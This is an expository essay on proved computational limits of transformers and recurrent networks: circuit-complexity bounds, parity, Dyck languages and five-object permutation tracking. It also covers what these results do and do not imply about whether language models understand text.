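# Formal limits of transformers and recurrent models, and what they show about learning from text

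## Language models as formal objects, and what a proved limit says

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all the large ones are transformers, a design Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. An older design, the recurrent network, processes a text piece by piece and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes. Computer scientists have proved theorems about what both designs can and cannot compute, for recurrent networks since the 1990s and for transformers since about 2019. Other theorems concern the text itself, and show that under stated assumptions no learner given only text can learn certain facts about meaning. People often cite both groups of theorems to argue that a system trained to predict the next word cannot come to understand language. How far the theorems support that argument depends on exactly what each one states and which object it concerns,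 so the definitions come first.

### Next-token training

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text, which is why *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of lecture notes, defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings.

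Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the prefix "The food was" as an example. In an illustration with invented numbers, the training text continues this prefix with "delicious" half of the time, "expensive" a quarter of the time, and "bland" and "cold" an eighth of the time each. A model that gives each of the four words a probability of 1/4 has a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits whichever word appears. Its perplexity, a term used in *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024), is 4, which means it does as well as guessing at random among four words. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies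 has a loss of 1 bit for "delicious", 2 for "expensive" and 3 for either of the others, which averages to ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. No assignment of probabilities gives a lower average.

In general, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of each continuation, so the minimum loss is usually above zero. Those frequencies are the model's target, and they depend only on the text. *A Mathematical Exploration* gives three reasons not to expect a model to reach this target in practice: the optimisation may fail, the data are finite, and the network may be unable to express the target.

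### How the two designs compute a prediction

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer's computation layer by layer. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. Every later layer has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Attention then uses these weights to average all the values, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the vector at position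 i. Several of these computations, called "heads", run in parallel. The feed-forward part, a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

In models that generate text, a mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position uses only itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into the prediction. This run from input to prediction is called a single pass.

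The most important property for the theorems is that the number of layers does not depend on the input. A text of a hundred thousand tokens goes through the same layers as a text of ten, so the model does more computation in parallel on the longer text but no more consecutive steps, unless it generates intermediate tokens and takes them as input (chain of thought).

A recurrent network, by contrast, keeps a state h and updates it at each token x by a fixed rule, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A longer text gets more consecutive steps, one per token, but all the information used later has to fit into a fixed-size state. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* compares this to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol.

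### Formal languages and four examples

To prove anything about such networks, theorists need exactly defined tasks, which they mostly take from formal language theory. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a formal language is any set of strings over the alphabet. A network recognises a language if it correctly classifies every string as inside or outside the language. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, describe the usual way to turn a transformer into a recogniser, which is to replace the output layer with one that gives a single probability and accept a string if that probability is at least one half. Experimenters often train next-symbol predictors instead. According to *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023), pure recognisers are hard to train and need examples of strings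 both inside and outside the language.

Four tasks come up again and again in this literature.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. If we start at "even" and flip at every 1, the string 10110 gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd. It ends on "odd", so it belongs to the parity language. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare this to a light switch that 1 flips and 0 leaves alone. Changing any single bit changes the answer.

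Majority is the task of saying whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1. The answer is yes for 10110, where three of the five bits are 1, and no for 1100, where only half are. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a construction that lets a transformer do this with one attention head. If all attention scores are equal, the head returns the average of the bits, which is 3/5 for 10110, and the transformer then compares that average with 1/2. The average is much less help with parity, because the answer changes with each additional 1, and in a string of 100,000 bits one extra 1 moves the average by only 0.00001.

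The Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly nested brackets, with Dyck-k using k kinds of bracket. Dyck-1 can be checked with a counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. For (()()) the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the string belongs because the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. Counting is not enough for two kinds of bracket. In ([)] each kind balances on its own, but the string does not belong because the round bracket closes while the more recent square bracket is still open. Checking the nesting requires tracking which brackets are open and in what order. Linguists and computer scientists care about the Dyck languages because, as Strobl and colleagues recall, every context-free language (the class that covers ordinary nested grammar) can be obtained from a Dyck language by simple operations.

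The last example is the composition of permutations of five objects, which theorists call the S5 word problem. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation as five digits, where the first digit is the place the first object moves to, and so on. Applying 42315 to ABCDE moves A to place 4 and D to place 1 and leaves the others where they are, which gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 to that row moves the object in place 3 to place 5, the one in place 4 to place 3, and the one in place 5 to place 4, which gives DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 turns ABCDE into the same row. Strobl and colleagues define a formal language as the set of strings of permutations that return every object to its starting place. The two permutations above do not form such a string, but adding 42153 as a third makes one.

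Five objects can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a finite automaton with 120 states can solve the problem for strings of any length. The problem is still the standard hard case of state tracking, which means keeping track of a system's current state through a series of updates. Li and colleagues cite a theorem, which Barrington proved in the 1980s, that many other tracking tasks, including simulating any finite automaton, can be converted into this one. Instances are easy to write in English ("swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5") or in code. In a benchmark from *Debugging code world models* (2026), each permutation is a line of Python that reassigns all the variables at once, and the task is to give their final values.

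### The form of a limit

According to a typical theorem in this field, every transformer of a certain kind, with its layers and weights fixed, gives the wrong answer on some string. That string can differ from one transformer to another, so the theorem does not establish a single length at which they all fail. A larger transformer may fail only on longer strings.

No such limit can exist for inputs up to a fixed length. For example, there are 2,046 non-empty bit strings of at most ten bits, so a table with 2,046 entries can recognise parity on all of them, and a large enough network can store that table. The table soon becomes impractically large, since there are about 10¹⁵ strings of length 50 alone, but a network may not need one. It can compose a sequence of permutations, for instance, by combining neighbouring pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and ten such rounds are enough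 for 1,024 permutations. So a proof that no fixed number of layers suffices for all lengths is compatible with a model that is right on every input it will ever receive.

Strobl and colleagues argue for studying unbounded length because a fixed maximum makes every language finite, which erases the differences the theory is meant to describe, and because the practical maximum keeps growing. They also point out that some predicted failures appear at short lengths. In one set of experiments, transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. This is a fair defence of the method, but a theorem about all lengths still can't be read as a forecast for a particular length.

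A theorem with explicit numbers shows how large the gap can be. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) study a chain of lookups, in which the answer from one table is the position to look up in the next. They prove that a text-generating transformer with L layers cannot follow a chain of L such steps if its width (heads times head dimension times bits of precision) is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is the input length. With L + 1 layers, a small model can. The result is mathematically striking because one extra layer replaces a width that must grow as a power of n. But for a single layer and 256,000 tokens, a context length that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for real models, the bound is about 2.2, and any real network is far wider than that. The theorem describes how the required size grows, but it rules out almost no networks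 at the lengths now in use.

Most of these limits are also worst-case claims. A recogniser has to be right about every string, so one error at any length is enough to refute it. Consider the language of bit strings that contain at least one 0. A program that accepts everything fails to recognise this language, even though it is almost perfect on average over random strings. At length 20, it is wrong only about the string of twenty 1s and right about the other 1,048,575. Merrill and colleagues conclude that certain networks cannot track the entities in a narrative, "at least in the worst case". The qualification is important because few stories shuffle five objects hundreds of times. Average-case limits are more informative about ordinary use, but they are harder to prove. Strobl and colleagues report one by Hahn from 2020, which concerns the average distance between a model's next-symbol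 probabilities and the true ones. It covers parity under particular assumptions about the network.

Some of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size, built only from AND, OR and NOT gates, provably cannot compute parity or majority. But very little has been proved about the limits of circuits that also have majority-vote gates, which are closer to real transformers. Merrill and colleagues state that nobody has proved, without further assumptions, that even one problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time is beyond such circuits. The claim that a transformer cannot compose permutations of five objects in a single pass therefore rests on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the conditional theorem would still be true, but the limit would no longer hold. Chen and colleagues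 present their result as the first limit on multi-layer text-generating transformers that needs no such conjecture. Some older results need none either, but they apply to an idealised network in which each attention head picks out exactly one position, which is not how trained networks work.

### Four questions

People who draw conclusions about understanding from these theorems often conflate four questions. Which functions are representable, meaning that some setting of the weights computes them? Which of those settings does training find? What could a learner with no limits of its own learn from the text? And what does understanding require?

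Representability is necessary for successful training but does not guarantee it. Strobl and colleagues list a transformer that recognises parity, which Chiang and Cholak built by hand in 2022. Yet the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on parity failed to fit even the training examples, which they interpret as a problem with optimisation and not a limit on what the network can express. The failure therefore does not confirm an impossibility theorem, even though such a theorem would have predicted it. Nor does a proof that no transformer computes a function at every input length show that training will fail in practice, because training may still find an approximation that works at every length tested.

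What the text determines does not depend on the network. In the light switch example, suppose the log records every flip but not whether the lamp was on at the start. A model may compute the parity of the flips without error and still be unable to tell whether the lamp is on now. More layers or more pages of the same log would not help. The theorem of Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith about learning meaning from text is of this type. It would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, so a proof that transformers can express more than previously thought would not affect it. Conversely, if the log does record that the lamp started off, the text determines the answer, but a weak network can still get it wrong.

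The question about understanding is not mathematical, and no theorem on the other three questions answers it. The 120-state automaton tracks five shuffled objects without error through any number of swaps, but hardly anyone would say that it understands shuffling. A person can understand shuffling quite well and still lose track of the cups after a dozen swaps. At least in this case, exact performance at unbounded length seems neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. Anyone who argues from a limit on computation, or on what text determines, to a conclusion about understanding therefore has to add a premise about which abilities understanding consists in, and defend that premise on other grounds.

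## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

Theorists have proved more about representability than about the other three questions, partly because representability depends only on how the network is defined, not on data or training. Most of their theorems about a single pass compare transformers with Boolean circuits.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit passes n input bits through gates. Each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives, and the last gate's bit is the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. Each circuit handles only one input length, so recognising a formal language takes a family of circuits, one for every length.

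AC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates when the depth stays fixed as n grows and the size grows no faster than some power of n. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. For example, a circuit can check whether a string contains two 1s in a row by using one AND gate for each neighbouring pair of bits and a single OR gate over their outputs. Its depth is 2 however long the string is.

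TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. With these gates, a circuit can compute parity as well as majority. Adding constant 0s or 1s to a majority gate's inputs turns it into a test for "at least j ones", for any j. A circuit can run this test for every j in parallel, combine the results for j and j+1 into a test for "exactly j ones", and join the tests for odd j with an OR gate. For the input 10110, the test for exactly three ones succeeds, and because three is odd, the circuit outputs 1. The circuit needs about 2n gates for inputs of length n, and its depth is 4 for every n.

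NC1 circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of n. Such a circuit can compute the parity of eight bits in three rounds by combining neighbours in pairs. It can compose a sequence of permutations of five objects the same way, because a circuit of fixed size can compose two of them. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The conjecture from the previous section is that NC1 is larger, and the claim about five objects depends on it.

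These definitions allow a family to contain a different circuit for each length, so the choice of circuits can itself encode the answer. For example, if a language's strings contain only 1s, membership depends on length alone. A family can recognise the language by using a circuit that always answers yes at the right lengths and one that always answers no at the others, even if no computer program could recognise it. Theorists rule this out by requiring uniformity, which means that a simple program must be able to describe the circuit for length n.

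Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits suit transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy, the older ranking of languages by the grammars or automata they require, because a transformer computes in parallel with a fixed number of layers. The usual proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and stacks the results, so the depth of the stack is constant because the number of layers is. Which gates the small circuits need depends mostly on how attention combines information from different positions.

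### Why confidence on parity fades

Hahn (2019) published the first proofs of limits of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. One such limit is that, in a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, replacing any one symbol except the last in a string of length n changes the vector used for the prediction by at most a constant divided by n.

This happens because attention is diluted across the input. With fixed weights and bounded vectors, the attention scores stay within a fixed range, so no position can receive more than a constant times 1/n of the attention. The exchanged symbol affects the output only through shares of that size. Hahn also assumes that the rest of the network is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning it can magnify a small change by no more than a fixed factor.

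This limits how well a transformer can predict parity, because changing any bit changes the answer. Suppose the constant is 1 and applies to the logit, the score that the output layer converts into a probability. At n = 10, two strings that differ in one bit can have logits at most 0.1 apart. At best, the transformer assigns +0.05 to the odd string and −0.05 to the even one, which gives probabilities of 0.5125 and 0.4875 that the string is odd. At n = 1,000, the logits are ±0.0005 and the probabilities are 0.500125 and 0.499875. The transformer still classifies every string correctly, but its loss rises from 0.964 bits to 0.9996, close to the 1 bit that random guessing would give. Hahn proved that a softmax transformer's loss in predicting the next symbol of parity strings approaches chance level as the strings get longer. For Dyck-2, the loss stays above the best possible value by a constant.

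He did not prove that the transformer gives wrong answers, and he explains why that would be hard. A proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would show that NC1 is larger than TC0, which complexity theorists have long failed to prove.

The constant in Hahn's bound can also be very large. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, one position can receive e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight of another. A head can then put nearly all its weight on one position in any string of ordinary length, so dilution hardly matters for a task such as checking whether the first bit is 1. This doesn't help in the same way with parity, which depends on every bit, because a fixed number of heads cannot cover a growing number of bits one by one.

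### A transformer that recognises parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, took up the question Hahn had left open and built a two-layer softmax transformer that recognises parity at every length. Their construction places a marker at position 0, before the string, so 10110 occupies positions 1 to 5 and the total length n, including the marker, is 6. The vector at each position i includes i/n and a number that alternates between +1 and −1.

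In the first layer, a head attends equally to all positions and obtains the fraction of 1s, k/n, which is 3/6 for this string. From the marker it obtains 1/n. The feed-forward part at each position then tests whether its own position number equals k. It computes

max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1),

divided by n. At position 3 the three terms give 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. At position 2 they give 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and at every other position they also cancel. Only position 3 now carries a non-zero value.

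The second layer determines whether the position with this value is odd or even. One head gives extra weight to the odd positions and another to the even ones, and the network subtracts the second head's result from the first's. Position 3 is odd, so the difference is positive and the transformer accepts. The network thus counts the 1s and then uses the position numbering to look up whether the count is odd.

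When n is even, the logit has size 2·tanh(c)/n². It is positive for strings with an odd number of 1s and negative for the others. The constant c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions, and tanh(c) is always below 1. At n = 10 the logit's size is therefore at most 0.02, which gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.505. At n = 1,000 the limits are 0.000002 and 0.5000005. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors.

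This network meets all of Hahn's assumptions without contradicting his theorem, because the theorem limits a transformer's confidence, and a transformer can be right with very little confidence. To get high confidence too, Chiang and Cholak had to drop one of the assumptions, and they chose Lipschitz continuity. They added layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It turns the vector (s, −s) into (1, −1) for every positive s, however small, and into (−1, 1) for every negative s. Because the output jumps when s crosses zero, the component can magnify a small change by any amount. With layer normalisation, they could make the loss as low as they liked at all lengths.

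Real implementations prevent this jump because they add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, an s of 0.000002 becomes about 0.0006 instead of 1. Chiang and Cholak point out that Hahn's theorem then applies again. They conclude that low loss can depend on small details of the model and is probably not a very useful measure of what a network can express. That seems right, although the loss is what training is designed to reduce.

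A different repair for the first-bit task is to multiply the attention scores by log n. The scores then no longer stay in a fixed range, and the attention on the first position doesn't fade. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, this keeps the logit above 1/4 in size at every length.

The parity network's position vectors are slightly artificial because they contain i/n, which depends on the length of the string. The vector for position 3, for example, is different in a longer string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a construction without this dependence, but it uses a third layer.

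### Hard attention and AC0

Hahn's other theorem is stronger, but it applies to hard attention, an idealisation in which a head reads only the position with the highest score, or the leftmost such position if several tie. The theorem holds regardless of the size of the weights or the type of feed-forward network. For any such transformer, one can fix, say, a tenth of the bits in a long string so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length of the string.

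The proof removes the layers one at a time. For a given head in the first layer, some bits would get the highest attention score if they had the right value. If we fix a few of those bits to that value, the head attends to them whatever the rest of the string contains. The difficulty is doing this for every head at every position while fixing only a small share of the bits. Hahn fixes most of these bits at random and shows that the choice works for every head at once with probability above zero, so a suitable choice must exist. Each vector in the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so we can treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the argument on the next one.

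Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, we have fixed 100 of them, and the transformer's output depends on only 50 of the other 900. Flipping any of the remaining 850 changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong about one of the two strings. A similar argument rules out Dyck-1, and therefore Dyck languages with more kinds of bracket. The argument fails for a language such as "all bits are 1", because fixing one bit to 0 settles the answer. A hard-attention transformer can recognise that language with a single head that attends to a 0 if there is one.

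Hahn adapted the method from a proof by Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) that parity is outside AC0. Strobl and colleagues report that Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) generalised this connection by proving that leftmost-hard attention transformers recognise only languages in AC0.

Their proof relies on the small amount of information each position holds under hard attention. Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends on one symbol and one position number, so the number of possible vectors is the size of the alphabet times n. Each head then adds the vector from one other position. With H heads, the number of possibilities after the layer is at most the old number to the power H + 1, which is still polynomial in n, so a number of bits proportional to log n is enough to tell them apart. Any function of those bits has a truth table of polynomial size, so a polynomial number of AND, OR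 and NOT gates can compute it. To find the position with the highest score, the circuit uses one AND gate per candidate, which checks that the candidate loses to none of the others.

Hard-attention transformers can recognize only languages in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof by Barceló and colleagues (2024) that AC0 also contains languages no hard-attention transformer can recognize.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) showed that transformers with one version of hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages. These transformers have no position vectors, each position reads only strictly earlier positions, and ties go to the rightmost position. A language is star-free if we can build it from finite sets of strings by union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" operator that stands for any number of repetitions. For example, the set of strings over a and b in which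 no a comes after a b is star-free, because it is the complement of "anything, b, anything, a, anything", and "anything" is the complement of the empty set. Dyck languages with a maximum nesting depth are also star-free. Star-free descriptions can express the order of events but not counting in cycles, so they cannot express parity.

One of the proofs translates star-free languages into temporal logic, whose formulas describe what happened earlier in a string. The main operator is "since", as in "a colon occurred earlier, and every symbol since then has been a letter". A single hard-attention head can evaluate this statement by reading the most recent earlier position that doesn't hold a letter. The statement is true if that position holds a colon. Nested formulas need more layers. Strobl and colleagues note that the transformers recognise fewer languages if each position may also read itself.

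### Averages and majority gates

Saturated attention is a more realistic idealisation than hard attention. In saturated attention, a head averages equally over all positions that tie for the highest score. Such a head can compute majority by the averaging construction from the previous section, so the AC0 limit no longer applies.

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) proved that these transformers stay within TC0 if their internal numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. The proof follows the same plan as for hard attention, except that the circuit must also add n numbers and divide the sum, which majority gates can do in constant depth.

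Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) extended the limit to softmax attention assuming log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal number can grow in proportion to log n. Softmax requires exponentials, but a circuit can store their values in a table because the inputs have so few bits. Merrill and Sabharwal then tightened the uniformity condition so that a program running in logarithmic time can check individual gates and connections in the circuit. Chiang (2025), the most recent result of this type, also places log-precision softmax transformers in uniform TC0.

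Log precision is close to practice. Numbering the positions in a context of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits, and models compute with 16 or 32 bits. Constant precision would be the more literal assumption, since a real model doesn't switch to a larger number format when the text gets longer. However, a head that attends equally to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, and a fixed number format rounds that weight to zero when n is large enough. In a theory with constant precision, transformers therefore couldn't average over long strings, and averaging is a large part of what makes softmax attention stronger than hard attention.

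### Why five shuffled objects are probably out of reach

A limit of TC0 still allows parity, majority, sorting and integer multiplication, but it is restrictive for state tracking because of Barrington's theorem from the previous section. By that theorem, AC0 circuits can rewrite every problem in NC1 as a sequence of permutations of five objects.

The rewriting represents a bit by a permutation. If the bit is 1, we apply some permutation p, and if it is 0, we leave the objects where they are. To compute the AND of two bits with permutations p and q, we write down four steps: p, q, undo p, undo q. If either bit is 0, its steps do nothing and the other bit's steps cancel. If both bits are 1, the objects end up out of place, as long as p followed by q differs from q followed by p. A NOT gate needs only a fixed extra permutation, and we can build an OR gate from AND and NOT. Each level of AND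 gates makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit with log₂ n levels turns into only roughly n² permutations.

The construction needs five objects because the permutation produced by one gate has to serve as the p or q of the next. We can choose permutations of five objects so that this works at any depth, but with four or fewer objects, the four-step trick leaves every object in place after a few levels.

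If a log-precision transformer could recognise the S5 language in a single pass, its computation would be in TC0. We could then place Barrington's rewriting circuits in front of the transformer and solve every problem in NC1 with constant depth and majority gates, so TC0 and NC1 would be equal. If the two classes differ, as conjectured, no such transformer exists. The same reasoning applies to evaluating Boolean formulas, which is also among the hardest problems in NC1.

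Parity is the version of this problem with two objects, where 1 swaps them and 0 does nothing. A log-precision transformer may therefore solve it for two objects at every length but fail with five. Strobl and colleagues give an example from ordinary language, phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation roughly permutes the people it could refer to. The phrases people use are too short for the limit to matter much.

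### How the verdict depends on the assumptions

The table lists these results and some others under different assumptions about precision and width. "Fixed" width means that the vectors have the same number of entries at every input length.

| Attention | Precision | Masking | Width | Languages recognised | Parity | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, leftmost wins ties | Any fraction | None | Fixed | Part of AC0 | No | No |
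| Hard, rightmost wins ties, no position vectors | Unlimited | Earlier positions only | Fixed | Exactly the star-free languages | No | No |
| Softmax, no position vectors | Constant | Earlier positions only | Fixed | Part of the star-free languages | No | No |
| Saturated or softmax | Constant | None | Fixed | Nothing outside AC0 | No | No |
| Saturated or softmax | Proportional to log n | None | Fixed | Nothing outside TC0 | Not excluded | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
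| Softmax | Proportional to log n | Current and earlier positions | Grows as a power of n | Exactly TC0 | Yes | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Softmax | Real numbers | Either | Fixed | Not every language, but some that no program can recognise | Yes | Open |

Whether a transformer can compute majority depends on its type of attention and its numerical precision. Computing it is impossible with hard attention, possible with saturated attention at log precision, and impossible with either saturated or softmax attention at constant precision. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) study how sums behave in a fixed number format. In one of their examples, a format with three significant binary digits cannot represent 9 and rounds it to 8, so a counter that adds 1 at a time never gets past 8. Every fixed format has some number of repetitions after which adding more copies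 of the same value no longer changes the sum.

In the original transformer design, one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. Without position vectors, transformers of this design can recognise "exactly five a's" at fixed precision, but not "more a's than b's". At unlimited precision the reverse is true, so neither assumption makes them strictly more powerful. An average over the string is the same for five a's in ten symbols as for ten a's in twenty, so it can be used to tell which symbol is more common but not how many there are.

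A transformer that uses real numbers of unlimited precision can recognise a language that no computer program can recognise. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. One of its weights is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a certain universal computer halts on random input. Ω is well defined, but no program can compute it. The transformer averages the bits of a string and accepts if the fraction of 1s is below Ω. Nobody could build this transformer, because nobody can write down the weight. The example is a good reason to be careful with any claim about transformers that relies on unlimited precision.

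Even so, Dooley and colleagues prove that real-valued transformers have limits, without relying on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1. They use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which a family of functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. They show that for a transformer architecture of fixed size, with all possible weights, this number grows no faster than n⁴, where n is the length of the string. A symmetric function's value depends only on how often each symbol occurs. Over six symbols, the number of combinations of counts grows as n⁵, and a symmetric function may answer yes or no to each of them independently. For long enough strings there are therefore more patterns than the architecture can produce, and there are some symmetric functions that no real-valued transformer can compute. The proof does not identify a particular function that these transformers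 cannot compute, and it leaves the S5 problem open for them.

Width has a smaller effect. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) let the width grow as a power of n and obtained transformers that recognise all of TC0 at log precision and all of AC0 at constant precision. The limits for these two levels of precision are therefore the best possible for networks that may get wider as the text gets longer. The true limit may be lower for a network of fixed width. All the entries in the table assume a single pass, and letting the model generate intermediate tokens expands what it can compute much more than any of these changes.

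### Constructions and C-RASP

Most of the theorems so far are upper bounds. They place everything a kind of transformer can recognise inside some class, but they don't imply that it can recognise everything in that class. The table lists parity as "not excluded" for log-precision transformers of fixed width because parity's membership in TC0 doesn't prove that they can recognise it. Showing that a transformer can do something requires a lower bound, usually an explicit construction such as Chiang and Cholak's parity network. Strobl and colleagues list several others, including a log-precision transformer by Yao and colleagues (2021) that generates Dyck-k for any number of bracket types, using softmax in some heads and hard attention in others.

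C-RASP, a small programming language by Yang and Chiang (2024), makes it unnecessary to set weights by hand. A C-RASP program compiles directly into a masked softmax transformer, so writing a program for a task shows that such a transformer can perform it. As Altabaa and colleagues describe it, a program keeps a list of true-or-false values and whole-number counts at every position. The only operation that moves information between positions is a prefix count, which gives the number of positions up to the current one where some value is true.

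A program for Majority counts the 1s and the 0s in each prefix and compares the two counts at the last position. A program for Dyck-1 counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks every position where there are more closing than opening brackets. It then counts the marks and accepts the string if there are none and the two bracket counts are equal at the last position. For the string `())(`, the opening counts are 1, 1, 1, 2 and the closing counts are 0, 1, 2, 2. The totals are equal, but the program rejects the string because the third position is marked.

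A prefix count compiles to an attention head whose query and key matrices are zero, so the head returns the fraction of positions so far where the value is true. Two such fractions at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the counts.

C-RASP covers strictly less than TC0. It includes majority, which is outside AC0, but lacks some star-free languages, which are all in AC0, so neither C-RASP nor AC0 contains the other. C-RASP mainly leaves out attention that depends on content. A head in a real transformer can attend to an earlier position whose key matches its query, while a C-RASP count treats all earlier positions alike. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for one retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently, any C-RASP program must be exponentially large. A transformer may therefore still be able to perform a task that has no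 short C-RASP program by using attention to retrieve information from matching positions.

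## What recurrent models can compute

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot compose sequences of permutations of five objects in a single pass for sequences of every length. A recurrent network takes one step per token, so it only has to update its record of where the objects are at each step. It is limited by how much its state can hold and by the kinds of update its design allows.

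### Unlimited precision and finite automata

*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) proved that a recurrent network with fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, so it can compute anything a computer program can. At each step, every unit takes a weighted sum of the units' values and the input, adds a constant and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

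A recurrent network has a fixed number of units, so to simulate a Turing machine's unlimited tape, Siegelmann and Sontag store a whole stack in one number. A stack of height s becomes the binary fraction with s ones after the point, so height 3 is 0.111, or 7/8. To push an item, the network halves the number and adds 1/2, which gives 15/16. To pop it, the network doubles the number and subtracts 1, which returns it to 7/8. To test whether the stack is empty, the network doubles the number and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other. Three stacks are enough to simulate any Turing machine. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), Siegelmann and Sontag reduced the network to about 1,000 units and showed that the simulation needs only linear time.

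A stack of height s takes s binary digits. If the number format has eight digits and drops the ninth, the network cannot distinguish height 8 from height 9. The same 1991 paper points out that in the extreme case, where each unit can only output 0 or 1, the network is a finite automaton. More generally, N units with p bits each have at most 2^(Np) joint states.

The theorem also assumes that the network can run for as long as it needs after the input ends, whereas a language model has to make a prediction after every token. Extra time does not make up for limited precision, because a network with a fixed number of bits and no new input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on.

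A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton, as is every physical computer with a fixed memory, but it can have a very large number of states. A network with 1,000 units of 16 bits can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. Parity needs two states and the S5 problem needs 120, so a recurrent network with fixed precision can solve both at every length. It cannot count without a bound, so it cannot solve majority or recognize the Dyck languages at every length.

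*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers cases between these extremes, where a network's precision grows with the input length n. With log precision, meaning a number of bits proportional to log n, recurrent networks can solve only problems in L, the class that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n. They can solve some of the hardest problems in that class. If the number of bits may grow as a power of n, they can solve some of the hardest problems in P, the class that a program can solve in polynomial time.

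### Why LSTMs count better than GRUs

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) studied what recurrent networks can compute with finite-precision numbers and one step per token. They compared two popular designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to control how much of the old state it keeps.

An LSTM updates its memory cell by cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, where f and i are gates and g is a new value between −1 and 1. If both gates are fully open, and g is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell is the counter that Dyck-1 requires. A GRU updates its state by hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)gₜ. This is a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range. To count higher, a GRU has to fit more values into the same interval.

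An LSTM cell can hold the number 1,000 in ten bits, while Siegelmann and Sontag's fractions would need 1,000 digits to hold it. An LSTM's counter also fails eventually, but at a much higher count. When Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings such as aaabbb, the LSTM learned to count up on each a and down on each b, and it handled longer strings than the GRU did.

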